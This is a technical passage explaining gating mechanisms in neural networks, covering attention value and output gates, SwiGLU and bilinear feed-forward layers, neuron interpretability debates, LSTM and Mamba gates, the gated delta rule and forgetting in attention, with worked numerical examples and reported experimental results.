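Here $a$ is a factor computed from the input, $\bar{a}$ is its running average during training and $N$ is the number of positions. The first term has the same effect as an output gate with one value per head, because multiplying every weight by $a$ multiplies the head's output by $a$. The second term is new, and it adds or subtracts the same small weight at every position. When $a$ is below its average, the head mixes in some of the plain average of all the values.

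### Abstention and noise filtering

Wang proposed in September 2026 that the competing explanations each describe part of what a gate supplies. In his account, softmax attention lacks abstention, the ability to write nothing when the text contains nothing relevant, and noise filtering, the ability to weaken a value because of what it contains.

Filtering is useful because networks often represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then overlap, so a head that reads one of them also picks up traces of others, and a weighted average passes these traces on as fully as the signal. A gate computed from each value can remove a noisy value before the values are averaged. An output gate acts after averaging, so it can suppress the head's whole output but can't remove a single noisy value.

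A value gate also provides some abstention. Let position $i$ have attention weight $\alpha_i$, value $v_i$ and gate $g_i$. Define $Z = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, the share of the attention that gets past the gates. As long as $Z$ is above zero, multiplying and dividing by it gives Wang's lemma:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i g_i v_i \;=\; Z \sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_i v_i, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_i = \frac{\alpha_i g_i}{Z}$$

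The new weights $\tilde{\alpha}_i$ sum to 1 because the products $\alpha_i g_i$ sum to $Z$. Gating the values is therefore the same as re-weighting the attention and then multiplying the head's output by the scalar $Z$.

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying these by gates of 1, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.665, 0.049 and 0.018, which sum to $Z$, about 0.73. Dividing the products by $Z$ gives new weights of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The head now reads almost entirely from the first position, and its output is scaled by about 0.73.

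The factor $Z$ also depends on which token is attending. For a token with the weights in the reverse order (0.090, 0.245 and 0.665), the same gates give a $Z$ of only 0.27. The same gates can therefore reduce a head's output more at one token than at another. If every gate were 0.2, $Z$ would be 0.2 for every token and the weights would stay the same, which is global scaling of the head's output.

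To test whether re-weighting alone was useful, Wang trained models with the gates applied to the attention weights before softmax normalised them. This keeps $\tilde{\alpha}_i$ and drops $Z$. The gates opened almost completely, with averages between 0.987 and 0.999, and the loss changed by no more than 0.0017 at any of the three sizes tested. A gate that can only move weight from one value to another seems to be of little use. Gating helps when the gate can remove a value without giving its weight to the others.

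### Measuring the two abilities separately

Wang tested the sink logit as part of a larger comparison. The sink logit provides only abstention, and he used two gates on the values for filtering. The norm gate closes when a value vector is short. The projection gate is a sigmoid of a learned weighted sum of the value's components, so it can respond to the vector's direction. The table gives the reduction in loss with its standard error.

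| Comparison | 10 million parameters | 50 million | 124 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit against standard attention | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Projection gate against standard attention | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | Not trained |
| Both against standard attention | 0.0221 ± 0.0029 | 0.0133 ± 0.0018 | 0.0106 ± 0.0022 | 0.0193 ± 0.0057 |
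| Adding the projection gate to a sink logit | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |
| Adding the norm gate to a sink logit | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |

Wang concludes that gating helps the smallest models almost entirely through abstention, and that filtering contributes as much as abstention once models reach 350 million parameters. If so, studies that test models of different sizes would reach different explanations without any of them being wrong.

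The data support this only loosely. At 350 million parameters, the sink logit's benefit in the three runs was 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, so the average is not very informative. Filtering contributed several times as much as abstention in two of the runs, but only about an eighth as much in the third. It is also uncertain whether filtering's benefit grows with model size. The projection gate added slightly less at 124 million parameters than at 50 million, and the rise after that is about the size of its error. At the small end, Wang describes the projection gate's filtering benefit as zero in the text, but his table gives 0.0036, or 16% of the combined benefit.

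The overlap between the two benefits is small in absolute terms but large relative to the benefits themselves, though he describes them as largely additive. At 124 million parameters, the sink logit alone gives 0.0052, the projection gate alone gives 0.0091, and both together give 0.0106. The sink logit therefore adds only 0.0015 to the gate, because the gate already provides most of its benefit, as one would expect from the factor $Z$.

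The sinks behaved much as they did in the Qwen study. At 124 million parameters, the standard model put 6.0% of its attention on the first position, and the model with a sink logit put 0.5% there. The model with the projection gate still put 7.1% there, but it kept the first token's value at full length and closed the gate on it, whereas the standard model shrank that value to 0.42 of the usual length.

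### Do the gates remove noise?

A lower loss doesn't prove that the gates are filtering out interference, so Wang added interference to test this. In each head, he took the shortest quarter of the value vectors and added to each one a value vector from elsewhere in the evaluation data, almost always from another text. He scaled the added vectors to a fixed fraction of the median length of the head's value vectors, 0.4 in the first result column below and 0.8 in the second. The results are from single models with 124 million parameters.

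| Model | Rise in loss, fraction 0.4 | Rise in loss, fraction 0.8 | Attention on the altered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.110 | 2.63 | 36% |
| Sink logit | 0.021 | 0.13 | 20% |
| Norm gate | 0.042 | 4.40 | 44% |
| Projection gate | 0.029 | 0.26 | 22% |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 0.020 | 0.18 | 19% |

The sink logit has no filter and protects the model by drawing attention away from the altered values. The model with the norm gate attended to those values more than the standard model did but had less than half the damage at the lower level, so the gate must have blocked some of the noise.

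Each gate has a weakness that follows from its design. Enough noise makes a short vector long, which opens the norm gate and explains the rise of 4.40. The projection gate failed when the noise pointed in the direction the gate reads. At a fraction of 0.4 and with half the values altered, such noise raised the loss by 0.562, compared with 0.052 for noise in a random direction.

This shows that the gates can filter noise, but not that they do so in ordinary text. There, the token at a position accounted for 77 to 81% of the variation in the gate values. The gates were most closed for line breaks, commas, full stops and words such as "the" and "and", and more open for words such as "not" and "more". Much of what the gates have learned seems to be to let less through for common tokens that carry little content, whatever the context.

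Wang's account also doesn't explain all of the Qwen controls. One control rescales each head's output with RMSNorm after the averaging, so it can't filter individual values. It also sets the output to a standard length, so a head can't abstain by producing a short vector, although it could still produce one in a direction that the output matrix ignores. Filtering and abstention therefore don't obviously explain why normalisation gives two thirds of the improvement. Trained constants gave 41%, and they can't respond to irrelevant text or noisy values. Wang tested neither these controls nor an output gate, and his largest model is a small fraction of the size of the Qwen models. Abstention and filtering are probably part of the explanation, but some of the gain seems to come from making the network easier to train.

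### Gates in released models

Output gates moved quickly from experiments into released models. The published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-Next uses the study's most effective gate. Alibaba Cloud says the model has 80 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time. Only a quarter of its layers use standard attention, and these have the output gate. The others are Gated DeltaNet layers, which summarise the text in a fixed-size memory.

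Raschka explains in *gated attention* that one matrix in the Qwen3-Next code produces both the queries and the gate scores. The code computes attention, multiplies the result by the sigmoid of those scores and then applies the output matrix. The later Qwen3.5 keeps the same three-to-one ratio of Gated DeltaNet layers to attention layers, with 45 and 15 in its 397-billion-parameter version. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5's attention layers also have the sigmoid gate, and argues that the gate matters more when a model has so few layers that can access any part of the text.

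Other developers have adopted variations. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) has a gate value for every component of its heads' outputs, computed from the compressed vector that also supplies the queries. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model uses a sink logit instead of a gate. Wang found that the phantom position received 34% of the attention in that model's layers that attend to the whole text and 48% in layers that attend to only a limited stretch of it.

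According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 also uses gated attention. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and an advertised context of a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 24 use gated attention over the whole text and 69 keep a fixed-size memory. Its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, and the published results for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens. The Qwen results may be a poor guide to what happens beyond that, because gating's large advantage appeared after YaRN had changed the model's position encoding, and Kimi K3 has no position encoding.

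Rizwan and colleagues will count the attention sink in the released model as fixed if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention at every length up to a million tokens, and as not fixed if it receives more than 20% at any length. They can measure this only in the 24 attention layers, because the other layers have no attention weights. They also plan to test whether the model finds facts equally well throughout the text, since a model without a sink could still be worse at finding facts in the middle.

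## What do gates do in feed-forward and recurrent layers?

Gates on attention outputs control what a head passes on after reading from other positions. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, and in most current language models each contains thousands of gates. In recurrent layers, gates instead control how much of a running memory carries over from one step to the next.

### GLU and SwiGLU

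A plain feed-forward layer computes $W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$. Each row of $W_1$ determines what one neuron responds to, and the matching column of $W_2$ is the vector that neuron adds to the residual stream.

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, gave each neuron two rows instead of one. Their gated linear unit (GLU) multiplies the results:

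$$\text{GLU}(x) = \sigma(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)$$

SwiGLU, the version in Llama and Qwen models, replaces the sigmoid with SiLU:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = W_d\,\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The matrices $W_g$, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are the gate, up and down projections. For a single neuron, the gate and up projections each give one number, and the neuron's activation depends on both:

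| Gate projection | Up projection | GLU activation | SwiGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.91 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.91 | −5.72 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0.09 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.09 | 0.28 |

When the gate projection is 3, the up projection passes through with its sign intact. At −3, very little passes through, and SwiGLU reverses its sign. The reversed signal is always small relative to the up projection because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

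A sigmoid gate can only shrink a signal, but SiLU has no upper limit, so a SwiGLU gate can make a signal larger than its ungated value. For example, raising the gate projection from 3 to 6 increases the first SwiGLU activation from 5.72 to 11.97. A SwiGLU neuron can also add or subtract its output vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these layers in otherwise similar transformers. The gated versions have three matrices instead of two, so he gave them a third fewer neurons to keep the models the same size. After 524,288 training steps, the loss on held-out text was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.663 with GLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. It was 1.648 when he removed the gate's non-linear function and multiplied the two projections directly. In repeated shorter runs, each design's loss had a standard deviation of 0.01 or less.

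Multiplication alone gave about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, and applying a sigmoid to the gate halved that gain. Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers worked better and jokingly credited "divine benevolence".

### What does multiplication add?

Suppose $x$ is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and $z$ is 1 normally and −1 after "not". The product $xz$ gives the right sentiment in all four cases, including 1 for "not bad". No weighted sum $ax + bz + c$ has the right sign in all four. It would have to be positive for both "good" and "not bad", which requires $c > 0$, and negative for both "bad" and "not good", which requires $c < 0$. The size and direction of $x$'s effect depend on $z$ in a product but are fixed in a weighted sum.

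Two ReLU neurons can solve this puzzle, because $\text{ReLU}(x+z) + \text{ReLU}(-x-z) - 1$ also gives the four right answers. But it doesn't match the product for all inputs. At $x = z = 3$, it gives 5 instead of 9.

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, put the difference in general terms. They write a layer that combines two inputs as

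$$f(x, z) = z^\top \mathbb{W}\, x + Uz + Vx + b$$

where $\mathbb{W}$ holds one matrix for each output. An ordinary layer has only the last three terms. Jayakumar and colleagues proved that adding the first term to ReLU networks strictly enlarges the set of functions they can represent exactly. It is easy to see why the two sets differ. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so if both inputs keep growing in proportion, its output eventually grows along a straight line, while a product grows with the square.

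A large enough ReLU network can still approximate a product as closely as one likes on a limited range of inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that ungated networks can't perform the tasks that gated ones do. The practical argument for gates is efficiency, since a gated layer computes the product directly instead of assembling it from many pieces.

Addition can also act as a switch, because a strong negative input turns a ReLU neuron off whatever else it receives. *The Quarks of Attention* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2022) distinguishes this additive control from two kinds of multiplication, one acting on a neuron's output and the other on a single connection. It measures what a gate adds by the change in capacity, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions a unit can compute as its weights vary. A neuron with $n$ binary inputs and a yes-or-no output has a capacity of about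 $n^2$. Letting a second such neuron gate the first raises the capacity to about $2n^2$.

With 100 inputs, that is an increase from 10,000 to 20,000. A neuron that can weight every pair of inputs reaches about 500,000, but it needs about 5,000 weights, compared with 200 for the gated pair. All three come to about 100 per weight, so by this count a gate adds no more per weight than extra weights elsewhere would. Its advantage must come from making some functions easier to compute. For example, Baldi and Vershynin show that gating lets some basic circuits use fewer layers.

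### Bilinear layers

The layer in which Shazeer removed the gate's non-linear function is a bilinear layer:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Neither projection is clearly the gate here, since swapping them changes nothing. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this layer because its weights alone show what it computes. Choose any direction $u$ in the output, such as the one that stands for a particular answer. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows belonging to neuron $a$, the output along $u$ is

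$$u^\top g(x) = \sum_a u_a (w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i (p_i^\top x)^2$$

The symmetric matrix $Q$ collects the weights of all the neurons, and $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern that the layer responds to. The pattern raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

A neuron that multiplies the first component of its input by the second outputs 12 for the input (3, 4). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length 1, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. The input's component along the first eigenvector is 4.95, which contributes ½ × 4.95² ≈ 12.25. Its component along the second is −0.71, which contributes −½ × (−0.71)² ≈ −0.25. The two contributions add up to the neuron's output of 12.

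Doubling the input from (3, 4) to (6, 8) quadruples the output from 12 to 48, and reversing the sign of both numbers leaves the output unchanged. In a transformer, the normalisation layer usually removes the effect of the input's overall size first, but if a feature's share of the normalised vector doubles, its own term still quadruples. Products in SwiGLU can behave similarly when both projections respond to the same direction and the gate is open. The early blocks that create massive activations depend on this kind of quadratic growth.

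Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to recognise handwritten digits and displayed the eigenvectors for each digit as images. The leading eigenvectors resembled strokes and outlines of the digits, and keeping only a few per digit barely reduced accuracy. When the researchers trained the network without adding noise to the images, many eigenvectors had specks in places that have little to do with a digit's shape, a sign of overfitting visible in the weights. They also used the weights to design small changes to an image that made the network misread it.

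This shows what a layer does much more directly than collecting inputs that activate it. But it is exact only for a single layer, because stacking two bilinear layers gives a polynomial of degree four, for which no equally simple decomposition exists. In Shazeer's comparison, a bilinear layer also had a loss 0.012 higher than SwiGLU, or about 1.2% higher perplexity. Developers have mostly preferred SwiGLU, but the formula doesn't apply to it because its gate is non-linear.

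### Can people read gated neurons?

The natural unit to study in a SwiGLU layer is the single neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes it as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, its column of the down projection, and the context determines the multiple.

Researchers had mostly given up on reading neurons one by one because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They usually attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 15 October 2026) argued that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish it.

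By one estimate, roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. A SwiGLU neuron has two poles because the product of its gate and linear branch can be positive or negative. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, would therefore count as two clean poles.

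One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector. The neuron could be said to have two jobs because it responds to two topics, or one job because its output is the same for both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

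The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. He describes it as a rough guide that depends on several choices by the auditor. One is how many of the weaker activations to include. A neuron that fires strongly on the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and the auditor must decide whether those are the same job. Another is whether to look at the text that comes next. Some apparently unrelated activity in the *Titanic* neuron turned out to predict the word "boat", which a tool that checked only the preceding text had missed. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

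Cammarata attributes most of the remaining inconsistency in what neurons respond to to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A famous image neuron responded to cat faces and car fronts, and he reinterprets it as a detector of V-shapes.

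The dispute is mainly about how generous such readings are. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He considers the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him (having several unrelated meanings). The "iy" neuron shows why this matters, because each step in the chain is reasonable, but if every chain of reasonable steps counts as one job, the category can cover a great deal.

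The rise from an earlier figure of 1.7% is also smaller than it looks, because the two numbers aren't directly comparable, as thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% came from a 2023 OpenAI project that tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata returned to that model, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model hadn't changed, so better tools and different criteria must account for that rise. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is in how he judged the neurons.

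A companion study tested descriptions of neurons in ways that rely less on the judge. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and write descriptions of them. A second model that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, activations simulated token by token from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. This result covers only stretches where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

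Strong activations seem to matter most. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts at each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Still, that increase is not negligible. For a loss of 1.8, about that of the ungated mixture-of-experts model in Qiu and colleagues' study, 2.9% would be 0.052, which is more than the 0.045 improvement from the best output gate in that study.

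inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models and fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Larger models are sparser in proportion, but an explanation of a single prediction has more neurons to cover.

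Even a correct label for every neuron may not explain what the neurons do together. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could take on a dangerous role in combination with a neuron for something as innocent as socks. Shone and Dunlap's result for single neurons is more reassuring, since a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron may therefore contribute several concepts across all texts but only one in a given sentence, because the context determines what the gate lets through.

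In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as names for things than as "control flow", and he prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. That question suits a layer made of gates. Counting the neurons that have one main job doesn't answer it, but removing neurons and tracing what changes, as both follow-up studies did, comes closer.

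### One step of an LSTM

In a feed-forward layer, the effect of a gate ends with the current token, except where attention later carries it to other positions. A recurrent network's gates act on a memory that persists, so their effects accumulate. The LSTM has a memory vector $c$, called the cell, and an output vector $h$. In its usual form, it computes four things from the new input and the previous output: a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$, an output gate $o_t$ and a candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ for what to store. The gates use a sigmoid and the candidate uses tanh. Then

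$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Suppose one component of the memory holds 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.6. The network keeps 1.8 of the old value and adds −0.3, which makes the new value 1.5. If the output gate is 0.2, only 0.2 × tanh(1.5) ≈ 0.18 reaches the rest of the network. The output gate doesn't change the stored value, so a later step can pass on more of it by opening the gate.

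The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate and always kept the old memory in full. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added one in *Learning to Forget* (2000) so that the network could clear its memory on long streams of input. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared eight LSTM variants on speech, handwriting and music. Removing the forget gate or the tanh on the output hurt performance most.

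An old memory entry is scaled by the product of all the forget gate values since it was written. After 20 steps with a factor of 0.9, $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so about 12% of the entry remains. A factor of 0.99 would leave 82%, and 0.5 would leave about one millionth. Small differences near 1 therefore determine whether a network can remember something for a sentence or for a page. During training, the error signal travelling back along the memory shrinks by the same product.

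Because the forget gate's values are multiplied across steps, its starting value matters too. With a score of 0, the gate starts at 0.5 and erases almost everything within 20 steps, leaving little signal for it to learn to stay open. A starting offset of 1 raises the gate to 0.73. The amount left after 20 steps is still only about 0.2%, but that is about 2,000 times as much as before. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, found that this change closed the gap between the LSTM and a rival design.

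Units in trained LSTM language models develop a wide range of memory spans. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Vo and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit's timescale as $-1/\ln f$, where $f$ is the factor by which the forget gate multiplies a memory entry at each step. This is the number of steps the entry takes to shrink to 37% of its size, about 9.5 for $f = 0.9$ and 99.5 for $f = 0.99$. Statistical dependence between words falls off with distance more slowly than any single exponential, but a suitable mixture of fast and slow units can approximate it. The timescales LSTMs learned from English text were close to the mixture predicted by the theory. Imposing that mixture during training improved predictions, especially of rare words.

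### Mamba's selection as a gate

Mamba also carries a state from step to step, but its equations come from a system that changes continuously in time. A step size $\Delta_t$ determines how long the current input acts on the state. Mamba computes this step size from the input, which makes the model selective. In the simplest case, with one number as the state and a natural decay rate of 1, the update is

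$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta_t})\, x_t$$

Mamba obtains the step size by applying softplus to a score $z_t$, which gives $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{z_t})$. Substituting this into the first factor gives

$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_t}} = 1 - \sigma(z_t)$$

With $g_t = \sigma(z_t)$, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t$$

This is an ordinary sigmoid gate. A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, so the input replaces most of the old state. A score of −4 gives 0.018, and the state hardly changes. After 20 inputs with that score, 70% of the original state would remain. Unlike the LSTM's forget and input gates, the factors on the old state and the input add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

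In a full Mamba layer, each channel has several state components that share a step size but have different decay rates. A step size of 0.105 leaves 90% of a component with a decay rate of 1 and 99% of one with a rate of 0.1. The model also uses the input to compute how to write to the state and how to read from it.

Selective copying, a task in which a few important tokens are scattered among noise, shows how much gating over time matters. The *Mamba* paper tested selective and non-selective state updates, each with and without a gate in the surrounding block that multiplies the signal at each position.

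| | No in-place gate | In-place gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state update | 18.3% | 56.4% |
| Selective state update | 97.0% | 99.8% |

The in-place gate improved accuracy, but it couldn't replace selection, as expected from the paper's distinction between the two. Once the update was selective, the in-place gate added little.

### The gated delta rule

A vector is a small place to store a long text. Gated DeltaNet, the design used in three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-Next, keeps a matrix $S$ as its memory. Multiplying $S$ by a key retrieves the value stored under it. The simplest way to store a value $v$ under a key $k$ is to add $v k^\top$ to the matrix. But writing twice under the same key then returns the sum of the two values. The gated delta rule of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, has two factors to deal with old contents:

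$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Keys have length 1, and the layer computes both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the input. The term with $k_t k_t^\top$ erases a fraction $\beta_t$ of whatever the memory holds under the current key, before the last term writes the new value. The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks the entire memory. Suppose the memory holds 4 under one key and 6 under a second key at right angles to it, and the value 10 arrives for the first key:

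| Update | First key returns | Second key returns |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new value | 14 | 6 |
| Shrink by $\alpha = 0.9$, then add | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | 10 | 6 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 0.5$ | 7 | 6 |
| Gated delta rule, $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The factor $\alpha$ weakens every entry in the old memory by the same proportion. The factor $\beta$ is selective, but only as far as the keys are distinct. If the memory holds only the value 4 under the key (1, 0), and the value 10 arrives under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) with $\beta = 1$, the new key returns 10 as intended, but the value returned by the old key also changes, from 4 to 8.56.

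Yang and colleagues tested what each factor contributes by having models with 1.3 billion parameters find an item planted in a text. In 8,000 tokens of repetitive artificial text, the delta rule without decay succeeded about 99% of the time. Mamba-2, which has decay but no targeted erasing, succeeded about 30% of the time, and a model combining decay with the delta rule about 92%. In 4,000 tokens of real essays, the success rates were about 19%, 56% and 92%, respectively. Decay loses old items even when little else competes for the memory, but without decay, the memory fills up when the text contains a lot to store.

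Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from Moonshot AI, gives each component of the keys its own decay factor instead of using one $\alpha_t$ for the whole memory, so forgetting is also selective.

### Forgetting inside softmax attention

Softmax attention keeps every earlier token available and has no built-in decay. Lin, Nikishin and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, gave each head a forget gate $f_t$ between 0 and 1, computed from the token at position $t$. They add the logarithms of these gates to the attention score that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $j$:

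$$s'_{tj} = s_{tj} + \sum_{l=j+1}^{t} \ln f_l$$

Adding the logarithms of the forget gates to an attention score multiplies the score's exponential by the product of those gates, just as an LSTM multiplies older information by a product of forget factors. If every gate is 0.9, the score of a token 20 steps back drops by 2.1, and its attention weight relative to the current token's falls to 12% of what it would be without the gates.

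However, the effect on what the head reads can be quite different. If the current token and the old one both have a score of 1, their weights are 0.89 and 0.11. If the old token matches the query better and scores 4, it gets a weight of 0.71 despite the same decay. Once an entry in an LSTM has decayed, the LSTM can't recover it when it turns out to be relevant. The Forgetting Transformer still has the old token's key and value in full, so a strong enough match can outweigh the penalty. The weights still sum to 1, though, so these forget gates don't allow a head to write nothing.

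If every gate had the same fixed value, the penalty would grow in proportion to distance, which is how an older method called ALiBi works. Lin and colleagues found that gates computed from the input worked better than fixed ones. Their model predicted long texts better than a standard transformer did and needed no separate encoding of position. It also kept the transformer's advantage over recurrent models at finding facts in a long text.

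In many heads, the gate concentrated attention on recent text. In *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (2025), Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues skipped calculations for positions whose weights had decayed to negligible values. This removed about 70% of the computation in softmax attention without making the models worse. In the other heads, the decay was slow enough that they could still attend to distant text. This division fits Sun and colleagues' view that attention sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text, which a forget gate does directly.

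## How does gating differ in effect from scaling everything equally?

Multiplying a whole representation by a single factor usually doesn't change what the next layer of a transformer receives, because a normalisation layer cancels the factor. Normalisation doesn't cancel the differences created when a gate multiplies the components by different factors. But a uniform factor can still have selective effects later in the network, and models can also produce a uniform change in their output.

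### Normalisation cancels a global factor

Attention and feed-forward blocks don't read the residual stream directly. In GPT-2 and Llama models, each block reads a copy that RMSNorm or LayerNorm has brought to a standard size. For a representation with $H$ components, RMSNorm computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} x_h^2}$$

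where $\gamma$ holds trained constants. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $c$ also multiplies $\text{rms}(x)$ by $c$, so the two cancel:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(cx) = \frac{c\,x}{c\,\text{rms}(x)} \odot \gamma = \text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the components and adds a trained offset at the end, but the factor cancels in the same way. (In practice both formulas include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.)

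With every constant in $\gamma$ set to 1, the representation (3, 4) gives the following results:

| Operation | Result | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Double everything | (6, 8) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Gate with factors 1 and 0.25 | (3, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) |

The gate left the first component at 3 and suppressed the other. Normalisation then rescaled both, so the next block receives a first component 58% larger than it would have without the gate.

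Global scaling does have a delayed effect. The block reads the normalised copy, but it adds its output $u$ to the original stream, which still has its scaled length. The sum is

$$cx + u = c\left(x + \frac{u}{c}\right)$$

and the next normalisation layer removes the $c$ in front. Multiplying the stream by $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing the block's output by $c$. If a block adds (2, 0) to (3, 4), the representation turns by about 14 degrees. If something has first scaled the stream to (30, 40), the same addition turns it by less than 2 degrees. Every later block loses influence in this way, so enlarging the stream halfway through a model favours what the earlier layers wrote over what the later layers will add.

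### When a uniform factor becomes selective

A factor that enters after the normalisation layer doesn't cancel. Doubling a head's query, for example, doubles all the attention scores it computes at that token. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the attention weights move from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The factor was the same for all three positions, but it doubled the differences between their scores. In general, multiplying the scores by $c$ raises the ratio between any two weights to the power $c$:

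$$\frac{\alpha_i'}{\alpha_j'} = e^{\,c\,(s_i - s_j)} = \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}\right)^{c}$$

Scaling all of an attention head's scores equally changes the direction of its output, because it changes the weights that mix the values. For example, a head that gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to the values (4, 0) and (0, 4) outputs (3, 1). Doubling its scores changes the ratio of the weights from 3:1 to 9:1, so the head outputs (3.6, 0.4), which is about 12 degrees from the original direction.

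Scaling all inputs equally can also change which signals pass a threshold. Suppose a ReLU neuron first subtracts 1 from its input. Inputs of 0.8 and 3 give outputs of 0 and 2. Doubling both inputs changes the outputs to 0.6 and 5, so the weaker signal now gets through.

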